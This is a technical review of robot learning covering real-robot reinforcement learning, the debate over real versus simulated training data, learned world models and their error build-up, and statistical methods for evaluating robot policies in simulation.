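Training on real robots avoids the errors of simulated physics, so some researchers try to reduce the amount of training needed. Early attempts needed a lot of it. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that the QT-Opt project trained its grasping policies on over 580,000 real grasps.

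Newer methods start with a robot that can already do the task roughly. The company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, large networks that learn mostly from demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its Recap method then improves these models with reinforcement learning on real robots. The company says that people take over to show the robot how to recover from its mistakes, and that the robot also learns from its own attempts which actions led to better outcomes. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) reports that Recap more than doubled the rate of completed tasks and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest ones.

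Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning only to the most delicate part of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a 3 mm screw. A large model picks up the screwdriver as usual. For the delicate part, it compresses its internal representation of the scene into a short summary, which a much smaller network uses to adjust the large model's proposed movements. Training keeps these adjustments small unless a second small network, which estimates how well each movement will turn out, predicts that a larger change would work better. Because the small networks are quick to train, they can improve after every attempt.

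After 15 minutes of practice data on one task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, the robot's median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for people controlling the robot remotely. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations, which would be unlikely with imitation alone.

The whole process took two hours, of which resets and other overhead took up 105 minutes. Better learning methods could therefore save at most an eighth of the time, while eliminating the overhead would make the whole process eight times as fast.

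In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) automated much of this overhead on eight two-armed robots, each with its own coding agent. With some human feedback, the agents first wrote programs to keep each robot within safe limits, detect whether an attempt had succeeded, and reset the scene. They based the success checks on a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. One program used two camera angles to check that a zip tie had gone through its slot, because a single view could be misleading.

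The reset programs could put the robot at the start of the hardest step, with a pin held above its hole, for example. This gives some of the benefit of a simulator's saved states. The agents then tried different training methods, ran the resulting policies and copied ideas from one another, without human help.

Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. The time needed to learn to insert a pin into a 4 mm hole fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Learning was only about two and a half times as fast with eight times as many robots. The agents in the larger fleet spent more time reading each other's work, so each robot sat idle longer.

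Policies reached 99% success on several tasks, but the robot was allowed eight retries. A robot that succeeded on only 44% of independent attempts would reach 99% within eight. Xiao and colleagues argue that retries are a fair part of the test because the robot has to recover from the mess its last attempt left. Their argument is reasonable for pushing a block, but less so when the first mistake breaks something.

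In ENPIRE, three coding agents, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, wrote programs for the block-pushing task. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts.

### The dispute over real and simulated data

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks that robots need large amounts of real robot data, though he accepts simulated data as a supplement. His essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) compares simulation, videos of people and other substitutes to a spork, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but is not very good as either. Simulated data helps only with behavior that works both in the simulator and on the robot, and only if the model treats the two as the same situation. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so less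 of what it learns in the simulator carries over to the robot. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information that it could have used.

Levine develops the argument in Patel's interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). Patel asks why robots can't learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine answers that a pilot uses the simulator knowing that the goal is to fly a real plane, whereas a model trained on both simulated and real data is just learning two tasks. He thinks a model with a strong grounding in real data would make much better use of simulation. He also argues that a system can rehearse by inventing its own practice, but that "information about the world needs to get injected into the system."

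In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that simulation will play a much larger role. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate huge amounts of human text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. Robots trained only by imitation are still unreliable, and he thinks correcting them by hand on every new task is unworkable. He has a "high degree of confidence" that the solution is reinforcement learning in simulated copies of real scenes, using conventional physics simulators rather than video models that learn to predict what a camera will see.

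Vedder and Levine both want robots to begin with large-scale imitation and then learn from their own experience. They disagree mainly about where robots should get that experience. Copying a real scene in simulation also meets Levine's demand for information about the world, since the recordings supply it. It is unclear how much of that information remains when engineers turn it into rigid shapes, contact points and friction coefficients.

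The co-training results fit Levine's view of simulation as a supplement. Simulated data helped a great deal, and performance dropped when real data became too scarce. But they also show that a supplement can make up 99% of the training examples and teach a robot to handle objects missing from its real data. The results don't test his claim about more capable models, because Maddukuri and colleagues trained fairly small networks. *Point Bridge* hides the differences between simulated and real images, a practice Levine warns against, and its transfer improved. His warning could still hold for tasks that depend on the discarded details, such as noticing that a cup is wet.

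World Labs' cable tasks are the best support for Vedder's claim because they involve soft objects and prolonged contact, where simulators should be weakest. But without success rates, they show only that transfer from simulation to reality is possible for such tasks. ReSkill's results suggest that a policy may still need real-world practice after simulation to become reliable.

Physical Intelligence's results support Vedder's claim that reinforcement learning can improve on imitation, but they weaken the case for doing it in a simulator. If 15 minutes of real practice is enough for a difficult step, a thousand such steps at two hours each would take eight robots about ten days. Robot time would then be manageable, and most of the work would be preparing each task so that a robot could practice it safely and repeatedly. Real-to-sim-to-real training requires similar work, because someone has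 to record and check each scene. Neither company reports how many hours of human work a new task takes.

Real practice is also more limited than the 15-minute figure suggests, because the robot was improving one short step, in one setting, that it could already do to some extent. Learning that step in a thousand different kitchens would require access to many real kitchens, while a simulator could generate variations of one copied kitchen overnight. Physical Intelligence's commercial service still depends on real data from each customer. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload their own recordings to adapt its models to their robots and tasks.

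In a direct comparison, two teams would get the same robot, the same pretrained model and the same budget of human and robot hours. One team would recreate the scenes in simulation and train there, while the other would practice on the robot. The tasks would need to include cloth, cables and tight insertions, and the final tests should use objects and rooms that neither team had seen. Detecting a difference as small as 95% versus 90% success would take over 400 real trials for each team.

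Testing Levine's claim about model size requires a separate experiment. A reader's comment under his essay suggests training robot models on increasing shares of synthetic data and checking whether performance drops. Researchers could repeat this with small and large models while keeping the amount of real data fixed. If Levine is right, simulated data should help the larger models less. If it helps them just as much, particularly on tasks with long contact, Levine would lose his main reason for expecting substitutes to fall behind.

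## World models learned from recorded data

Vedder expects robots to practice in conventional physics simulators, which need someone to specify every object's shape, mass and friction. A world model is a simulator that learns from recordings instead. Engineers train a neural network on videos of a robot and the commands it received, and the network learns to predict what the cameras will show after the next command. With enough recordings of towels, it can learn how towels fold without anyone measuring their stiffness.

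The tearing predictor for fusion plasmas also learned from recordings, but it predicted only a few quantities 25 milliseconds ahead. World models for robots usually predict whole images, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

### How training works

Training usually has four stages:

1. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, z. Another network, the decoder, turns z back into an image, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The encoder that Hansen and Wang (2026) describe in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* turns 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colors) into 4,096.
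2. A dynamics network receives the current z and the robot's action, and predicts the next z. The recording already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything.
3. A third network learns to predict the reward, meaning the score for that moment, from z.
4. The policy practices inside the predictions. It starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, the dynamics network predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the actions that led to high predicted rewards. Researchers call this training in imagination.

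The future is often uncertain. For example, a falling block may land on either side. A network that predicted the average of these outcomes would produce a blur between the two, so many current world models generate one plausible outcome at a time, starting from random noise and removing it in a few steps.

Rollouts inside the model are usually short, but an action can have consequences long after they end. A value network therefore estimates the total of all later rewards. For a rollout of three steps, the estimated return is

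r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V

where r₁ to r₃ are the predicted rewards and V is the value network's estimate for the last predicted state. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

### Dreamer on real robots and in Minecraft

The early versions of Dreamer, a series of programs that learn this way, add a fifth stage in which the improved policy acts in the real environment, the program adds the results to its recordings, and training continues. Training on the new recordings corrects the model in the situations the new policy reaches.

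*DayDreamer* (2022) describes four physical robots that learned with this loop, without any other simulator. They learned from scratch to walk, handle objects or navigate, using the same training settings. A wheeled robot learned to drive to a goal using only camera images. The robots still had to make mistakes on real hardware, but the policy could be trained on each recorded mistake many times.

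A later version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. It needed up to 100 million steps of its own play, or about 58 days at the game's 20 steps per second.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained only on 2,541 hours (about 106 days) of recorded human play in Minecraft. That is more play than the earlier version of Dreamer needed, but no half-trained policy had to act in the game, an advantage that would matter more on a physical robot.

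The world model first learned to predict the recordings. The policy learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the model. Each rollout started from a recorded moment, and a penalty kept the policy close to the imitated behavior.

The researchers then tested the policy in 1,000 hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before mining a diamond, in 29% of them. An imitation policy built on a large vision-language model made one in 11%. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only 0.7% of games, but it was the first program to do so from recordings alone.

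People tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside Dreamer 4's world model of Minecraft. They succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill the scene with structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 uses at most the last 9.6 seconds of video, so it can fail to preserve what lies behind the player.

Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, but the finished model runs in real time on one graphics processor. With the player's actions recorded for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved at least 85% of the benefit of having them all, by two measures of image accuracy. This could matter for robots, because videos of people handling objects are plentiful but contain no robot commands.

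Minecraft is easier to model than a kitchen, though. Its rules are the same in every game, and no robotics laboratory has 106 days of recordings of every task it cares about.

### A robot simulator from six hours of play

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built world models for six tasks on a two-armed robot, including threading a rope through clips, sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray, and putting a mug on a plate. Physics simulators handle materials like rope and loose piles badly.

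For each task, one person spent about six hours recording roughly 600 episodes of play, in which the robot interacted with the objects without having to complete the task. Each episode lasted about 20 seconds, for a total of 3.3 hours of movement. Training took around 18 hours on one H200 graphics processor. The model then ran at 15 images per second on a consumer graphics card and stayed stable for over ten minutes. One reason for this stability is that the researchers added a little noise to the earlier images during training, so that the model learned to work from imperfect input, such as the images it generates and then reuses when it runs.

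They didn't use reinforcement learning. Instead, people controlled the simulated robot while watching the predicted video, and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. The researchers trained imitation policies on these, on 100 real demonstrations, or on a mixture. Three of the methods had these average scores:

| Imitation method | Only simulated demonstrations | Only real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
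| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The scores give partial credit, and one of the five tasks took place in a physics simulator. Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of data comparable, which seems right for the first two methods. But π0.5, a large vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, lost almost 16 points without real demonstrations. Levine predicts this pattern because he thinks more capable models gain less from substitutes for real data, though with only ten real trials per task, the result is weak support for his view.

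The method saved robot time but probably not human time. People recorded play at about 100 episodes an hour, so 100 real demonstrations might have taken an hour or two. The six hours of play are worthwhile if people later record many more demonstrations or use the model for something else.

One such use is evaluating policies. The researchers trained four kinds of policy on real data and saved them at several points during training. On four tasks, they ran each policy from the same 20 starting configurations in the model and on the real robot. Policies that scored higher in the model generally scored higher in reality, though on three tasks the scores in the model were slightly too high. All 20 configurations came from the range covered by the model's training data, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would rank policies in unfamiliar situations.

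### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, did use reinforcement learning. Their two-armed robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it, and close a cardboard box. They started with π0.5 and trained it on recordings of each task, then improved it as follows:

1. From a recorded moment, the policy proposes a short sequence of movements.
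2. A video model predicts the next 25 images from each of three cameras, in under two seconds.
3. A value network estimates how far the task has progressed in each predicted image. The average of these estimates, minus the estimate for the starting image, is called the advantage. If progress is 0.40 at the start and averages 0.46 over the predicted images, the advantage is 0.06.
4. The policy trains on the proposed movements, each labeled with one of ten levels of advantage. On the real robot, the engineers ask the policy for movements with the highest level.

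The method never needs to predict a whole task, because the value network can judge progress along the way.

| Real task, 20 trials each | π0.5, demonstrations only | Recap | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

The most informative comparison is with Recap, Physical Intelligence's method from the previous section. Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same recordings, but only RISE practiced inside a world model. Across the three tasks, RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and Recap in 30, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Two methods that practiced on the real robot mostly made π0.5 worse, but one of them had only 70 practice attempts, so this is weak evidence about practice on real robots in general.

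RISE needed about 3,000 to 3,700 real recordings for each task, mostly human demonstrations. The paper doesn't give their total length, but at half a minute each, they would add up to 25 to 31 hours of movement per task. Training the video model took 16 H100 graphics processors about a week, then eight of them another three days. The value network took eight processors a further day, bringing the total to about 144 processor-days before any training of the policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces a physical burden with a computing one.

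Real recordings also remained important during the final training. On the brick task, the policy did best when real recordings made up 60% of its examples, succeeding 50% of the time. When they made up only 10%, its success rate fell to 5%. The humanoid in the previous section did best with only 1% real examples, but its simulated examples were complete, successful demonstrations, while RISE's were short fragments of varying quality.

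In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used less data. They gave a single-armed robot 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task, such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts per task, and the researchers used these to update the world model. The policy then made 500 simulated attempts per task. Another AI model picked out the ones that seemed to succeed, and the policy learned to imitate these and the real successes.

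Average success rose by 39.2 percentage points. But a policy that learned only from the successful real attempts gained about 27.6 points, so the world model accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Training on the simulated attempts may also make the policy worse if the videos are wrong. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports that success declined in a reproduction of VLAW, tested on one task in a physics simulator. It suggests checking that each predicted video matches the commanded movements before training on it.

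### How errors build up

An error in one prediction carries over to the next, because the model takes its own output as input. Suppose that in every situation, the model's prediction is wrong by at most ε in total variation, which means that it puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a result called the simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's return to

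γε / (1 − γ)²

The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the error in a policy's predicted return is at most γε/(1 − γ) of the maximum. With a per-step model error of ε = 0.01, this bound is 9% at γ = 0.9 and 99% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, where rewards a hundred steps away still matter, a model that is 99% right at every step might give almost no information about a policy's real return.

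Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula exaggerates. It adds another 1% of error at every step, so after 200 steps the model would have misplaced 200% of the probability, which is impossible. They show that after t steps, at least 0.99ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place. The largest possible error, as a share of the maximum return, is then

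γε / (1 − γ + γε)

| Discount factor γ | Simulation lemma | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.997 (used in Dreamer 4) | 332% | 77% |

A hypothetical robot earns one point for every step it holds a cup, and in reality it never drops the cup. In the model, the cup has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and the robot can't pick it up again. After 100 steps, the simulated robot is still holding the cup only 37% of the time. This is the largest error that a 1% error per step can produce.

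Results in practice are often better than this because most errors aren't permanent and many don't affect the reward. A video model may draw a shadow in the wrong place, which doesn't change the reward, or make a cup slip slightly, which the policy can correct by tightening its grip. Errors that raise the score can also cancel errors that lower it. A video model is wrong nearly all the time when measured by total variation on exact images, yet the models of ropes and mugs still ranked policies fairly well.

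However, the formula is too optimistic in assuming that the error stays below ε everywhere, including in situations the recordings never covered. Nobody can check this from the recordings, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards situations where the model overestimates the reward. Lobel and Parr also note that the best policy in the model may fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the error in the return. At γ = 0.99, that shortfall could reach 99% of the maximum.

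Lobel and Parr's formula can't be improved without further assumptions, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress has to come from how researchers train the model.

### The bias towards success

World models for robots tend to predict success when the real robot would fail. People record demonstrations to teach a task, so most recordings show the task going well. In these recordings, whenever the gripper closes around a cup, the cup rises. A model can predict them very accurately by learning that closing the gripper lifts the cup, wherever the fingers are.

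*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof that if the recordings contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit them as well as one that uses it, because the situation alone is enough to predict what happens next.

*MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, includes a real recording of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. A world model's video of the same attempt shows the robot lifting the carton cleanly, with no visual flaw to reveal the mistake, even though the written instruction specified that the lift would fail.

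Xu and colleagues measured the bias on a real robot arm. They adapted a world model to their laboratory using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real robot. In 65 cases, the predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

This is especially harmful in reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup carefully, which takes three seconds and works 95% of the time, or hastily, which takes one second and works 20% of the time. If the model predicts 95% success for both, its predicted rate is 19 cups a minute for careful grasping and 57 for hasty grasping. Training would then favor the hasty grasp, and the real robot would lift only 12 cups a minute.

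### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to include failures in the training data. Guo and colleagues tested their model on 50 real interactions, 20 of which had failed. After training on demonstrations alone, the model wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. Training it on the robot's own attempts as well reduced that number to one. The number of successes it mistook for failures rose only slightly, from two to four out of 30.

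Xu and colleagues produced failures on purpose by changing the actions in successful demonstrations partway through, for example loosening the grip or releasing the cup early. They ran the altered actions on the real robot and trained the model on the results, which included 90 failures. In two tests with 15 failing sequences each, the model predicted success-like outcomes for 10 of the 30, compared with 27 for a model trained longer on successes alone. Its predictions for successful actions hardly changed in the first test, so it hadn't simply started predicting failure more often for all actions.

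In simulation, they also compared these altered demonstrations with ordinary failures by a policy. With 140 failures of each kind, the model learned to distinguish good actions from bad ones much better from the altered demonstrations. This fits the proof above, because each altered demonstration shows a different action in a situation where the model already has a successful one.

But better predictions didn't make the robot perform better. The model also chose the robot's actions, and in one set of simulated tasks it succeeded 96.6% of the time with the repair and 96.8% without it. In some other tests, the repair made control worse. Training on failures with a cup also didn't clearly improve predictions for a cube.

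Short rollouts are a second remedy, since they give errors less time to build up. RISE allows at most two predictions in a row, each covering a short sequence of movements, before it returns to a recorded moment. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for longer tasks such as packing a phone, which has four stages. It starts rollouts from recorded moments at the beginning of each stage and scores each stage separately. If a task took 200 predictions and each was 99% reliable, a full rollout would stay accurate 13% of the time, compared with 61% for a single stage of 50 predictions. Success at packing the phone rose from 30% to 75% on the real robot, though Zhou and colleagues had made other improvements too.

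A third approach is to penalize uncertainty. If r is the predicted reward and u is a measure of the model's uncertainty, the policy trains on

r − λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, an action with a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.4 counts as only 0.2, so the policy gains little by exploiting it. This resembles the penalties used for the TCV plasma policy, except that the program finds the unreliable conditions itself.

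One measure of uncertainty is how much the model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise. Hansen and Wang tested this and two other measures on about 9,000 short videos from simulated robots and games, and all three tracked the model's actual errors. The errors were concentrated where training data was sparse. But a model can be consistently wrong. If every recorded grasp succeeded, the model may predict success from every random start, and the penalty for uncertainty will be close to zero. None of the results above shows how well such penalties work on a real robot, and Yang and colleagues leave the penalties to future work.

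Hansen and Wang used the same measures in the opposite way, to collect new data. Their program looked for actions with highly uncertain results and tried them in the actual environment. With just 50 new recordings, it adapted the world model to environments new to the model, although these were also simulated.

The fourth remedy, fresh data, has the best record. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compares world models trained on different amounts of task data, using a physics simulator in place of the real world. On one group of tasks, practice in a world model raised the success rate by 0.8 points when the model had no data from those tasks, and by 33.4 points after it had trained on about 500 episodes from them.

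*WorldSample* (2026) combines a world model with continued practice on physical robots. Its average success rate on five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for a method that also practiced on the robot but had no world model. The robot's own attempts were useful partly because they included failures and recoveries, which the demonstrations lacked.

### Actions the data never covered

A world model can't reliably predict the results of actions that its data never covered. For example, two cups may look identical, but one has a cracked handle that breaks when someone lifts the cup by it. If every recording shows the robot holding the cup by the rim, the recordings are the same for both cups, and no training method can be used to tell which one the robot has. The model will still generate a convincing video of the robot lifting the cup by its handle.

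Models can sometimes generalize correctly. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of Dreamer 4 with the players' actions recorded only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape. In two other worlds with very different scenery, it still achieved over three-quarters of the accuracy of a model trained with all the actions. But it had also been trained on videos of those worlds, and the controls worked the same way there. When a new action has a new effect, similar experience may mislead the model.

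Simulators based on equations have an advantage here, as the new plasma shapes on TCV showed. The equations can be wrong too, but engineers can often tell which effects are missing.

Before a world model can reliably predict the results of a new kind of action, someone usually has to try that action in reality and record the ways it can go wrong. A robot can drop a cup 90 times in a laboratory to provide this data, but nobody can collect failures that way in a large tokamak.

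## Testing robots and cars in simulation

Engineers also use simulators to measure how well a finished policy works, because real trials alone give imprecise estimates. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 46% to 88%, and halving that range takes about four times as many attempts. A simulator can run thousands of attempts overnight, but its average may be wrong by an unknown amount. Some methods therefore use a few real trials to correct the simulator and many simulated ones to reduce the effect of chance.

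### How many real trials a simulator can save

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adapt a standard statistical method known as control variates:

1. Run n real trials and score each one.
2. Simulate the same n situations, with the same starting positions, objects or traffic.
3. Simulate k more situations of the same kind, which nobody has tried in reality.
4. Compare the two simulated averages. If the n paired situations were easier in simulation than the k extra ones, the real trials were probably too easy as well, so lower the real average.

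As a formula, the corrected estimate is

estimate = real average + β × (extra simulated average − paired simulated average)

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose the robot that succeeded in 14 of 20 real attempts succeeds in 80% of the same 20 situations in simulation, but in only 70% of 1,000 others. With β = 0.69, the estimate falls from 70% to about 63%.

If the simulator scores every attempt 0.2 too high, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels. What matters is the correlation ρ between simulated and real scores from one trial to the next. Let σ² be the variance of the real scores and s² the variance of the simulated ones. The variance of the estimate is

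(σ² − 2βρσs + β²s²)/n + β²s²/k

The best choice of β is ρ(σ/s) × k/(k+n), which is where the 0.69 came from, with ρ = 0.7 and equal variances. Substituting it gives

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k+n))

Real trials alone would have a variance of σ²/n, so the second factor is the fraction of that variance that remains when simulation is added. With unlimited simulation, this fraction falls to 1 − ρ², and n real trials give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials without simulation.

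| Correlation ρ | One real trial does the work of at most | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 98% |

A moderately good simulator therefore saves fairly little, and most of the benefit comes as the correlation approaches 1.

### Results for cars and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues tested the method with a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle in 138 real drives through intersections and in simulations of those drives. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 more simulated scenes gave them an estimate as precise as 807 real scenes would have given.

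The number of extra scenes limited the gain here. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.995 would make 138 scenes worth nearly 14,000, but with only 781 extra scenes, even a perfect simulator could make the 138 worth no more than 138 + 781 = 919.

The correlation was probably so high because the simulator recreated the same drives with the same driving policy. The recording largely determines where the other cars are. A new version of the software might brake earlier or change lanes, and the simulator would then have to predict how other drivers respond.

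The method saved little real testing on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared 200 real runs with simulated ones, measuring how far the robot's speed was from the commanded speed, and found a correlation of only 0.07. They then used 50 of the pairs to fit a correction that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They equate the gain to 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the 50 pairs used for fitting, which can't also count towards the estimate. With those pairs included, the variance fell by about 6%, the same reduction as 12 more real runs would have given.

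### Results for robot arms

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a similar method, SureSim, on a robot arm that puts objects on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a simulated model of each from a single image. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of simulated trials with other objects. They repeated the calculation for 100 random selections of the pairs.

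One policy had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), had been trained with seven objects.

| Policy and test | Correlation ρ | Limit from the formula | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, various objects | 0.72 | 52% | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | about 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0% | none |

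The savings fall short of the limit mainly because SureSim offers a stronger guarantee. The formula compares variances, while SureSim calculates confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials and any pattern of scores between 0 and 1. With only 60 pairs, such an interval has to allow for large disagreements between simulation and reality that haven't appeared yet. This allowance is larger because the difference between a real and a simulated score can range from −1 to 1, while a real score ranges only from 0 to 1. For the tomato policy, SureSim's interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone, and would have been about 0.13 at the formula's limit.

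SureSim also fixes β at 1 instead of using the best value, which makes the interval a little wider. Running more simulations didn't help much. In the second test, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated trials.

The stronger guarantee has some value. Badithela and colleagues also tried Luo's method, using one simulator in place of reality so that they could check the answers. Adding simulated trials could make the method's confidence intervals less reliable, because it treats a variance estimated from a few pairs as exact.

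Both methods assume that the extra simulated situations are as difficult as the real ones. In the second test, π0 averaged 82% in simulation on the paired objects and 77% on the extra ones. If the extra objects were harder than those the robot will handle, the correction would make the estimate too low.

### Why an accurate simulator can save so little

The third test shows that a low correlation doesn't always mean a bad simulator. π0 averaged 98% of the full score on the real robot and 93% in simulation, but a robot that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict. This may partly explain the walking robot's result too, since its speed error typically varied by only about 13% from run to run.

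Chance also limits the correlation. Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of success in half of its situations and a 40% chance in the other half. A perfect simulator could calculate these chances exactly, but it still couldn't predict whether a particular attempt would succeed. The chances have a variance of 0.04 and the outcomes have a variance of 0.24, so

ρ² = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17

Even this perfect simulator would save at most 17% of the real trials. If engineers simulated each situation only once, luck would also affect the simulated result, and the saving would drop to about 3%. Badithela and colleagues therefore simulated 20 attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaged the results.

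### Correlation between policies

Many papers report much higher correlations because they average each policy's score over many trials, then check whether policies with higher averages in simulation also have higher averages in reality.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to evaluate eight robot-arm policies that already had scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots. The world model started from the first camera images of the real tests and generated 4,186 videos of the policies at work. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5. The evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on H100 processors, and the correlation with the real scores was 0.989.

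The formula needs the correlation between individual trials of the same policy, but 0.989 is the correlation between policies, so using it would wrongly give the result that each real trial could do the work of 46. Suppose one policy succeeds 30% of the time and another 90%, both in simulation and in reality, with luck alone deciding each attempt. The averages match perfectly, so the correlation between policies is 1. For either policy, though, the correlation from trial to trial is 0, and the simulator saves no real trials.

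Scores can also correlate well across policies even when individual videos have large errors. When people checked about 100 of RoboWorld's videos, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher than theirs on average. GPT-4o sometimes scored a video as a success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. Simulated objects also tended to break apart or change shape once the robot touched them. The 0-to-5 scale reduces the effect of these errors by giving partial credit for progress before the video goes wrong. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell to 0.901. With eight policies, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 0.54 to 0.98.

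Automatic judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, also make many mistakes. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 systems on FailBench, which tests whether a judge can tell if a robot has succeeded, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to put the robots in places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an underwater station. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with the original RoboArena results. They take this to suggest that the method could test robots for places where real trials are impractical. But the comparison included no real trials in those places. The result may only mean that some policies are better than others almost everywhere, which a simulator could detect without predicting the effects of a new environment.

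### Rankings and absolute scores

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated copies of real scenes from video, as World Labs does for training, and used them to test up to five policies on each of seven tasks. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.911. These are the results for three of the policies on four of the tasks, with the real success rate first and the simulated one second:

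| Task | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 40% / 40% | 92% / 88% | 28% / 28% |
| Stack a bowl and cup on a plate | 100% / 34% | 100% / 64% | 40% / 0% |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 48% / 4% | 60% / 20% | 32% / 0% |
| Put a cup in a lidded trash can | 20% / 0% | 48% / 4% | 0% / 0% |

The simulator's scores were almost exactly right for the marker and cup tasks. Its scores for the other three tasks were far too low, but it never ranked a worse policy above a better one.

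A ranking like this helps engineers decide which policies to try first on the robot and when to stop training. It can also justify dropping a policy that scores far below the rest. But they can't use it to decide whether a policy is good enough to deploy. Requiring a 90% success rate in simulation would have ruled out both policies that stacked the dishes perfectly in reality.

The differences between scores are unreliable too. Those two policies tied on the real robot but were 30 points apart in simulation. On the trash task, π0 and GR00T tied at zero in simulation, but π0 sometimes succeeded in reality. A correct ranking of three policies is weak evidence by itself, because a random order would be right one time in six if there were no ties. The average over seven tasks is more convincing.

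To learn more about long tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues ran some simulated trials with the first steps already done. In one task, the real robots had to open a drawer before storing a marker in it, while the simulated robots started with the drawer open. The three policies stored the marker 52%, 76% and 36% of the time in simulation, and 48%, 60% and 32% of the time in reality. These rates are close because the head start roughly offset the simulator's errors.

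Simulators also differ a lot in how well they rank policies. In PolaRiS, an earlier system for copying real scenes, the same five policies had a correlation of −0.40 between simulated and real performance on the task of putting a cup in a bowl, so policies that did better in reality tended to score worse in simulation. PolaRiS works better when each policy is first trained briefly on its simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped this step.

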